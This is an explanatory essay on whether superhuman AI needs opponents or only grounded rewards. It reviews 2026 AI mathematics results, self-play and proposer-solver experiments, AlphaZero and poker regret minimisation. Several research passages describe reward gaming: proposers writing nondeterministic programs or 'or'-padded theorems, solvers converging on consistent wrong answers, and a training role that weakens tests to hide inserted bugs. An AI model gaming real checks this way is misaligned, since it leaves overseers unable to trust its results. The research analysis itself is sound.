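- In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture concerns a problem about satisfying many constraints together, which can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.
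- Later that month, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.
- In December, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional space of a standard kind must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. A Claude model constructed one that doesn't.

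Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found in November while working with Claude. In August, Anthropic had reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude tried the same problem and failed, but improved a related bound.

These models still fail often. Liu records that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen. But no mathematician has solved so many hard problems in so many fields, so it is reasonable to call the models superhuman at solving problems that someone has already stated. Liu points out that research also includes discovering questions, understanding proofs and explaining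 them to others, and solving problems doesn't establish superhuman ability at those.

### What do the developers disclose about training?

The 2026 models are much stronger than AlphaProof, but they are weaker evidence about competition, because their developers disclose so little about training:

- For the unit-distance result, OpenAI describes a new general-purpose reasoning model. It adds that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, build a system around it to search through proof strategies or aim it at this problem in particular. It mentions neither opponents nor self-play.
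- For the ten results in August, OpenAI names an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. OpenAI does not describe the model's training.
- For the October manuscripts, Liu identifies the source only as an internal OpenAI model.
- For the August result on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic names an unreleased research version of Claude. It suggests that Claude doubted its own finding at first because training had taught it how hard open problems are and what AI models can't do. This hints at the influence of human writing and leaves open whether Claude also trained against rivals.
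- For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) gives the credit to an internal Claude research model, whose argument Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed.

None of this shows whether the models ever faced an adapting opponent. Describing them as "general-purpose" rules out specialised theorem provers, but a developer could have trained a general-purpose model partly on competitive games, or on problems from a proposer that earns reward when the model fails. We therefore can't count the 2026 results as examples of superhuman ability achieved either with or without competition.

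The number of agents a system uses also doesn't show whether it needed an opponent to become superhuman. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That number describes how OpenAI used a model after training it, and the agents could share one goal, as people at a large research institute might.

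An agent can look for faults in another agent's work without being its opponent. Liu describes Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. The checker lists errors and suggests repairs, and the two repeat this until the checker finds nothing wrong. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof working alone, while Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes using GPT-5.5. The criticism evidently helped, but neither agent's weights change during this process, and the checker gains nothing when the writer fails.

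### Problems borrowed from people

A defender of competition might object that these systems took their problems, and many of their ideas, from people who compete. Olympiad organisers write problems to rank contestants, and professional mathematicians race one another. When rumours of OpenAI's Unique Games proof spread in September 2026, three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine.

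People may have supplied the systems with ideas as well as problems. The complaint *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage in an OpenAI manuscript that resembles part of a decade-old paper the manuscript does not cite. The complaint assumes this paper was in the training data. Liu adds that specialists said key ideas behind the August results might have come from their own unpublished work.

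The training does depend on human data, but that doesn't make it competitive. The people who wrote Olympiad problems decades ago were not adapting to AlphaProof, and they lost nothing when it solved one. If rivalry among the people who produced the data were enough, a chatbot that only imitates text would count as competitively trained, because rivals wrote much of that text. Nearly every language model would then meet the requirement for competing agents, and developers could no longer use that requirement to decide what to do differently.

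Human culture is also cooperative. Volunteers worked together to build Lean and Mathlib, and Google DeepMind credits them with making AlphaProof possible. If AlphaProof inherits competition from the Olympiad, it also inherits these volunteers' cooperation.

The objection does expose a gap in the evidence, though, because none of these systems has shown that a lone learner can keep finding worthwhile problems without human help. AlphaProof generated variants for itself, but each started from a problem a person had written. People also chose AlphaTensor's problem. This gap matters a good deal to a company like Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to begin without human data, but less to the dispute about competition, because problems supplied by people do not come from a rival.

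The stock of unsolved problems is large. Chen and Jiang describe a database of about 700 questions from Erdős that were still marked as open. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through them, solved four by itself, and helped show that other people had already solved nine. A learner could run out of easy questions on such a list, but many of the rest would be hard enough to occupy a system well beyond human ability.

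### How far does the lesson reach?

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof did not need an opponent because they had another source of the results and fresh problems that an opponent supplies in Go. In mathematics, a proof checker shows whether a proof is correct, and unsolved problems provide the next tasks. AI should also be able to do without an opponent wherever solutions can be checked quickly and there are plenty of problems at a suitable level, as in parts of programming and engineering design.

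Much of mathematics meets these conditions only in part. Lean can check a proof only if someone has defined the necessary concepts in Lean. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaProof left geometry to another system because Lean's library did not cover it well enough. Research proofs can also run to hundreds of pages, and Liu notes that it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything. This makes it hard to give the kind of partial credit that helped a model learn the robot-sorting puzzles.

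Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of a standard set of test problems found systematic differences between the Lean versions and the originals. Such errors are mostly harmless in training, but they can invalidate a claimed discovery. When Go Check Yourself audited Anthropic's counterexample, it therefore traced the definitions and confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, about Hilbert spaces, where the question was open, and not about the broader class of Banach spaces, where counterexamples already existed.

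A correct proof of the right statement may still be a poor guide to what matters. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist complains that one of the August manuscripts buries its main idea and that the accompanying Lean proof gives him no understanding. Chen and Jiang see a similar obstacle to rewarding creativity, because mathematicians may need decades to recognise the importance of a new concept. A developer can't easily turn that recognition into a reward, and it isn't obvious that adding a rival would help.

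The lesson also may not apply where other people's choices determine whether an action is good. A fixed checker can verify a proof without considering what anyone else does, but it can't score a poker bluff without assuming something about how the other players will respond, because the bluff works only if they fold. AlphaTensor's success therefore doesn't show whether a poker program has to learn from opponents.

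## Does an opponent or adversarial problem-setter add anything to grounded rewards?

AlphaTensor didn't need an opponent, but competition could still help. Researchers have tested this on language models by adding either an opponent or a proposer that gets more reward when the solver fails. Several of these experiments produced large gains, but adding a rival usually introduces four things at once, any of which might explain the gains: grounding (in the tasks as well as the rewards), adaptivity (the tasks or opponents change as the learner improves), diversity (the learner meets many kinds of task) and opposed rewards.

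A helpful teacher can provide everything an opponent can except opposed rewards, so the most useful evidence comes from pairs of training runs that differ only in whether the rewards are opposed. Few such pairs exist, and the models in them are small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and none is superhuman.

### Opponents that improve

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards), and a negotiation over resources. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. After 400 training steps, they tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involves a game. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. When the same model was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger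 model, it reached only 39.7%.

They also trained models against opponents that never learned. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. The learner improved at first against fixed language models, then levelled off. Its win rate against one of these models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% after 16 steps to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, the model kept winning 50% to 53% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

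Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the learner was exploiting one opponent's fixed habits. That may be right, but the opponent hadn't become too easy. Ignoring draws, the quantity s(1 − s), which measures how much the rewards vary, was

0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234

near the end of training, and its maximum is 0.25. By this measure, each game still gave the learner nearly as much signal as a game against an equal would have. It may simply have seen too few kinds of play, in which case a varied pool of fixed opponents might have kept it improving.

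The experiment compares an adaptive opponent only with fixed ones, so it doesn't test rivalry against a non-adversarial curriculum, such as puzzles that a teacher adjusts to the learner's level. A game that both copies win or lose together would be a useful test, and Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as future work.

Training one model on both sides of a contest also caused a problem of its own. In some games one side wins more often however well it plays, so a reward of +1 for winning partly reflects which side the model happened to be on. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average, b, of the reward R for each game and each side:

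b ← αb + (1 − α)R.

Here α sets how slowly the average changes, and the model trains on the difference R − b. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its written thoughts shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

### How much comes from the games?

To find out what the model had carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Many single-player puzzles also require working through cases, so the skill isn't specific to contests. Liu and colleagues also mention ViGaL, which improved at mathematics through single-agent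 training on visual games.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the games from the effect of the rivalry. To get more games than SPIRAL's three, the researchers had a language model write new ones inside templates that fix how the reward works. A second model then implemented each game from the same written rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games and, after the researchers varied the rules, board sizes and notation, a collection of 336 variants.

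GameSmith trains a model in two stages. In the first, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. This stage doesn't count as competition in the sense used here, because the teacher's weights don't change and the student only imitates. In the second stage, the student plays against itself and learns from the results.

The first stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Li and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal amount of text in which the same teacher solved ordinary problems in logic, mathematics and spatial tracking. That model reached 60.8%, so reasoning without games produced 15.3 of the 17 points. When they kept the games but deleted the teacher's reasoning, the score fell to 28.8%, well below the starting score. Most of the benefit evidently came from training on a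 stronger model's reasoning, and using games instead of other problems added 1.7 points. The order was the same for two other models, but for the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems were better by 5.8 points.

Self-play then raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 2.4 points, from 62.5% to 64.9%, and the other three models by 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. Even these modest gains depended on replacing SPIRAL's running averages, which work poorly when a model meets each of several hundred variants only a few times. With those averages, self-play reached only 62.7%. Li and colleagues instead combined results from the current batch with a prediction based on similar games.

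The experiment did not include a comparison run of reinforcement learning on the ordinary problems, so we can't tell whether the 2.4 points came from having an opponent or from any further training on grounded rewards. Li and colleagues write that annotated data has no further use in the second stage, but the ordinary problems had known answers, so a program could have checked new attempts at them.

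One test isolated the effect of diversity by holding the number of recorded games constant. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families in use, adding more than about 1,000 recorded games made almost no difference. The students in this test had no opponent, yet the gain from more families was larger than any that self-play added afterwards. Variety mattered less in SPIRAL, where training on Kuhn poker alone raised the model's score to 43.4% and the other two games added about one point.

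A language model can also benefit from games played by other programs without facing an opponent itself. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained programs in the AlphaZero tradition to play board games against themselves. For each position, they recorded the program's chosen move, a plausible alternative and, where available, the opponent's likely reply. They checked every sequence of moves by replaying it, then turned the records into written explanations. After training on these, Qwen3-4B-Base improved its score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6% and its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%. This shows that the reasoning in such games can be passed on as text, though the process still involves competition because the board-game programs needed opponents.

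### Rewarding a proposer for the solver's failures

Proposer-solver training allows a cleaner test. Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero, with its adversarial difficulty reward, improved coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On average, it scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. So a model can get useful practice from problems it sets itself, provided a computer checks the answers. But the comparison varies both the source of the tasks and the proposer's reward, so it can't show what the adversarial reward contributed.

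*CompassPlay* tests this by varying the proposer's reward while keeping the grounded checks the same. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model in the Absolute Zero setting for 200 steps. "Solve-only" training updates the model on its solutions but never rewards it for its proposals. The helpful-task reward is the gradient alignment rule described earlier, which rewards tasks that should improve the solver on a set of reference problems. The table gives average accuracy.

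| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (solve-only) | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial difficulty | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Helpful tasks | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Solve-only training accounts for most of the improvement, with gains of 8.4 points on coding and 7.5 on mathematics. Adding the adversarial reward raised the coding score by another 1.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.3. Solve-only training still has some adaptivity because the proposer and solver share weights. The proposals keep changing as the solver learns, even though the proposals aren't rewarded.

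The developers ran solve-only training just once, so we can't tell how much its score would vary between runs, and its gap from the other methods could be partly luck. On mathematics, the three helpful-task runs beat the adversarial runs by an average of 2.7 points, but their own scores had a standard deviation of 2.9. On coding, the lead was smaller, at 1.5 points, but the runs varied much less.

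The helpful-task reward's advantage may also be partly due to extra information and computing time. Its reference set contained 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which gave its proposer information that the adversarial one never had. It also used 95 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 71 for the adversarial method. When both methods had used about 69 hours, its lead was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

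Rewarding a proposer for helping the solver can also fail in practice. CompassPlay tested its own version of SOAR, which rewards the proposer for measured improvement in the solver. That version finished at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, worse than the untrained model. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

#### Breaking and repairing software

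Software repair gives the most direct test of opposed rewards. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into real software and then fix them:

1. In the first role, the model explores a codebase, works out how to run its tests, and writes a change that breaks something. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug.
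2. Automatic checks confirm that some tests now fail when restored to full strength, and that every altered file contributes to the failure.
3. In the second role, the same model receives the missing tests and tries to repair the code. It earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.
4. The bug-writing role earns the most for a valid bug that the solver fixes only occasionally.

The trained model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained on human-written bug reports and tests for the same codebases.

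Wei and colleagues then removed the solver's results from the bug-writer's reward, so that it earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The bug-writer no longer gained when the solver failed, so the two were no longer rivals. Performance hardly changed, which means that opposed rewards had contributed almost nothing in this experiment. The researchers suggest that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the bug-writer to learn what makes a bug difficult. A less noisy estimate might therefore have given the adversarial reward more of an advantage.

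New bugs did seem to help, since a model that trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one that kept writing new ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the changing tasks, but the first model also missed the practice of writing bugs, which requires understanding the code well enough to break it. Writing bugs without fixing any, however, made the model worse. The kind of bug mattered too. When told only to insert a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes from the project's history.

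#### Inventing theorems

The best result for an adversarial reward comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a Stanford team gave a seven-billion-parameter model, the solver, 3,323 statements to prove in Lean, with eight attempts at each per round. For each statement the solver hasn't proved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, writes a simpler statement that might help. A third copy, the guide, scores the new statement for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is a difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score.

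The team compared methods partly by fitting a curve to the share of statements each had proved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share proved at the start, M is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway up, and B is its steepness. A, the ceiling the curve approaches as C grows, is the value that matters. When the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data, A typically moved by about 1.1%, so differences in A smaller than that mean little.

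The comparisons came out as follows:

- A conjecturer that earned the difficulty reward but never saw the unproved statements did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It wrote plenty of hard problems, but solving them didn't help with the original ones.
- A conjecturer that saw the unproved statements but received no training beat ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof used a fixed model to write its variants in much the same way.
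- Training that conjecturer with the difficulty reward did better still, with a ceiling of 65.5%.
- Adding the guide's score raised the ceiling to 67.1%, which was 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning.

An adversarial reward was therefore useless by itself here, but it improved a conjecturer that was already working on relevant problems. This is the strongest evidence in this section that competition helps. The improvement may still have come more from adaptivity than from rivalry, because the solver soon mastered the problems the untrained conjecturer could pose, and any reward that made the conjecturer keep changing its problems might have prevented that.

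CompassPlay tested a different reward on the same 3,323 statements, although its conjecturer started from statements that the solver had already proved. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,010 of the 3,323 with the adversarial difficulty reward and 2,031 with a reward for helpfulness and novelty. The difference is tiny and comes from single runs, but with the helpfulness and novelty reward the solver reached 2,010 using 40% less computing time. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the adversarial reward, so removing the rivalry helped only when the new reward was a reasonable measure of what the solver needed to learn.

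### Keeping bad tasks out

All these systems reject tasks that a checker can't handle. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this check fails. In their training loop, which is like Absolute Zero's, a four-billion-parameter model writes short Python programs and predicts what they print. The paper distinguishes the task gate, which controls which tasks enter training, from the reward, which scores the model's work on those tasks.

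The gate lets a program into training only if it runs successfully and prints the same thing twice. Without the gate, anything in the right format gets in. The solver's reward is either grounded or based on agreement. The grounded reward requires the answer to match the program's real output. Under the agreement reward, an answer that matches k of the 16 answers in its group, including itself, earns k/16. The proposer earns more when the solver gets its task wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

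Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Task gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
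| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Grounded | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run without the gate fell to almost zero, even when the solver's reward was grounded. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output could vary each time they were executed, for example because it depended on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Such a program has no single right answer, so the solver learns nothing from having its prediction compared with one particular output. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, and runs in that language with a grounded reward and no gate stayed close to where they started.

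The agreement reward failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the model learned in both settings to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. This happened faster when the proposer was graded against real outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which are the easiest for a solver to answer consistently.

They conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. This seems right for stability, since even the agreement reward worked well with the gate on. But the gate is itself a form of grounding. It runs each program and checks what happens, so the runs that rewarded agreement still depended on a real environment. The proposer gained from the solver's failures in all seven runs, so the experiment varied the grounding but not the opposition. The opposition didn't prevent the collapse, and where ambiguous tasks were possible,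 it gave the proposer a reason to write them.

This also helps explain why self-play works so smoothly in board games. Chess needs no separate gate because its rules determine the result of every finished game. GameSmith had to recreate that guarantee for its invented games by having a second model implement each one.

Small leaks in the gate are hard to notice from test scores alone. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the faulty programs through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but only 0.004 at 40%.

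### Why the loops level off

Most of these systems stop improving if they run long enough, which suggests that a rival can't supply fresh problems indefinitely. Yu and colleagues write that Absolute Zero and a similar method called R-Zero often level off quickly and can get worse. In the experiments with the task gate, the best Python run improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old tasks, and then stopped improving. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training pool.

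One cause is that proposers find easy ways to make problems difficult. When the Stanford team removed the guide, more than 80% of the conjecturer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of several claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding parts probably let the conjecturer make its theorems messier with little risk of making them false. The solver then had more problems to train on but learned less from them.

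The solver can also cause a loop to stall. In one version of the Lean experiment, the Stanford team used a common training method that made the solver almost deterministic, so it either proved a theorem in all eight attempts or failed in all eight. The conjecturer earned nothing in either case, so it also stopped learning.

A third cause is a lack of outside material. The proposer and solver usually start from the same model, so the proposer's problems come from what that model has already learned. Wei and colleagues argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python and still know little of what real software projects contain. Their own method therefore starts from existing codebases.

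Yu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a little outside material. Each time the proposer writes a question, their R-Few method shows it up to five human-written ones, drawn from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. With eight billion parameters, R-Zero averaged 53.7% on nine benchmarks, while R-Few reached 55.1% with 1% of the collection and 56.7% with 5%. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0%. With four billion parameters, training on the whole collection gave the better result, 54.3% to 50.7%. R-Few also trains the solver on the human questions, so some of its gain may come from this training and not from a better proposer.

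None of these remedies makes the proposer and solver more opposed. The guide discourages pointless difficulty, and human questions and real codebases add variety. The prover and conjecturer also cooperate in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), which models theorems as points in a network with links between related ones. The paper shows that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. In principle, then, this kind of growth doesn't require rewarding the conjecturer for defeating the prover. However, the result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, and real mathematics may not be as well connected as the theory requires.

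### Small models and small games

The models in these experiments are far from superhuman. SPIRAL's best all-round model, after training on tic-tac-toe, won 54% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, though a careful child can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe. It won only 33% of its negotiations. Across six games it averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model without this training.

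In the most impressive comparison, the Stanford team's seven-billion-parameter prover proved more of the 3,323 statements than a model with 671 billion parameters. But the smaller model trained on these statements throughout and made about 6.3 million attempts in all, while the larger one had four attempts at each statement. The smaller model also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though with about twice as many attempts.

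It is hard to predict how the results would change with stronger models. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, but in SPIRAL, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to reason improved by only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%. The Stanford team expects larger conjecturers to write better problems. If so, that should help a proposer rewarded for teaching at least as much as one rewarded for stumping the solver.

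## Do strategic games and negotiations require adversarial training partners?

The small games in those experiments served mainly as exercises in general reasoning. An opponent is much harder to do without when the aim is to win the game itself. Like the poker bluff mentioned earlier, a low offer in a negotiation can be shrewd or disastrous depending on who receives it. The reward is still grounded, since somebody wins the pot, but it measures a move only against the players in that game. Strategy is therefore the hardest case for the view that superhuman AI needs experience with grounded rewards but not competing agents.

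### Beating one player and being hard to beat

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular way of playing. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a player who always chooses paper earns

(1/2)(+1) + (1/4)(0) + (1/4)(−1) = 0.25

a game on average. Rock would earn 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. But someone who always plays paper loses every game to someone who always plays scissors.

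In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If u₁ is the first player's average reward and the two players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂, then

u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) for every alternative σ₁′,

and the same holds for the second player. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture from the earlier example meets this condition. The table compares it with other strategies.

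| Strategy | Average against the biased opponent | Average against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | −0.25 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can exploit the equal mixture, but it also wins nothing from the biased opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learned to exploit flawed hand-written opponents in two very small forms of poker while still holding up against equilibrium play. It trained against a league of its own best versions.

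An agent could learn by trial and error to play paper against the biased opponent. That would be single-agent grounded training, because the opponent never adapts. But the agent wouldn't learn from those games that always playing paper is risky. To learn to mix the three moves equally, it has to meet opponents who would exploit each habit, or at least take such opponents into account.

In some games a fixed opponent teaches everything. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against another agent w is simply

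φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

The choice of opponent then doesn't affect which agent is best, because an agent can only do better against any opponent by raising its own rating. Chess ratings work similarly, except that the difference in ratings is converted into a chance of winning, which levels off as it nears 100%. An agent rated 800 points above its opponent wins about 99% of the time and learns almost nothing from another win. Self-play avoids this by keeping the two sides evenly matched. A series of fixed opponents, each slightly stronger than the last, could do the same if a developer already had one.

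### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, had no such ladder and built its own. Its predecessors began by imitating human games, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also estimates the likely result of the game, v.
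2. A search tries out 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. This produces a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
3. The program chooses its moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and the improved network guides the next search.

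Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the network minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over all moves. The search acts as a teacher slightly better than the network, and the teacher improves whenever the network does. The final result keeps both of them grounded.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It remained better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm but also human data and hand-designed features.

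This is some of the best evidence that human data imposes a ceiling, a possibility the AlphaGo Zero paper had already raised. A program can get better at Go while remaining worse at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners meet "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but the program learned them only late in training. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the human games were contests too. The two networks differed in whether they learned from other players' games or their own.

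AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it trained for about nine hours in chess, twelve in shogi and thirteen days in Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 155 and lost six, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Self-play was clearly enough to beat the strongest people and programs at these games in ordinary play.

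### Why poker needs a different method

A good chess move is good no matter how often a player makes it, but in poker, as Facebook AI explains, the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to choose it. Bluffing may work for a player who does it rarely, but opponents soon call someone who bluffs constantly.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why this defeats AlphaZero's search. They change rock-paper-scissors so that a game counts double if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against that mixture, rock earns

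0.4(0) + 0.4(−1) + 0.2(+2) = 0,

and paper and scissors earn 0 as well. A search that gives each move a single value therefore finds three zeros, and nothing in three equal values says to play scissors half as often as rock.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind much of the progress in poker, adjusts probabilities directly. Regret again measures how much better a player could have done. Suppose that in the first round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper. The player scores −1, but would have scored 0 with paper and 1 with scissors, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses each move in proportion to its positive regret, so it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The opponent does the same, and both keep a running total of their regrets over many rounds.

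*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues) extended this idea to games with many decisions. Its method tracks regret separately for each situation a player can distinguish, such as holding a pair of kings after a particular series of bets. The paper proves that a player's total regret can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets in these situations, so reducing those regrets lowers the limit on the total. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. The averaging matters because the players' latest strategies may keep cycling while the average settles down.

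In a simplified form of two-player poker, two billion rounds produced a strategy that even the strongest possible opponent could beat by only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand, compared with 0.75 for a player who folded every hand. The simplified game had about 10¹² states and the real one nearly 10¹⁸, so this result did not guarantee the same performance in the real game. A faster version of the method later handled the full game of limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, ran it on 4,800 processors for 68 days. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the two-player game as essentially solved.

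Brown and colleagues returned to search and neural networks with a program called ReBeL. They imagine players who can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and a referee who can see the cards acts for them. Everyone can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. The strategy of the game is the same, but no player knows anything the others don't, so a search can treat these probabilities as the position. ReBeL learned by self-play over such positions and reached superhuman strength in two-player no-limit hold'em.

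The convergence proof for self-play covers only two-player zero-sum games. With more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, because the other players may choose strategies from different equilibria. Self-play can still work in practice. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus learned six-player poker by playing five copies of itself and beat elite professionals.

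### Can a program learn strategy without a rival?

Regret minimisation passes the three-part test for competition. But a program can also calculate an equilibrium without anyone playing. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let v be the lowest average reward that any opponent could force. The task is to make v as large as possible while satisfying

v ≤ p − s (if the opponent plays rock),
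v ≤ s − r (if the opponent plays paper),
v ≤ r − p (if the opponent plays scissors),

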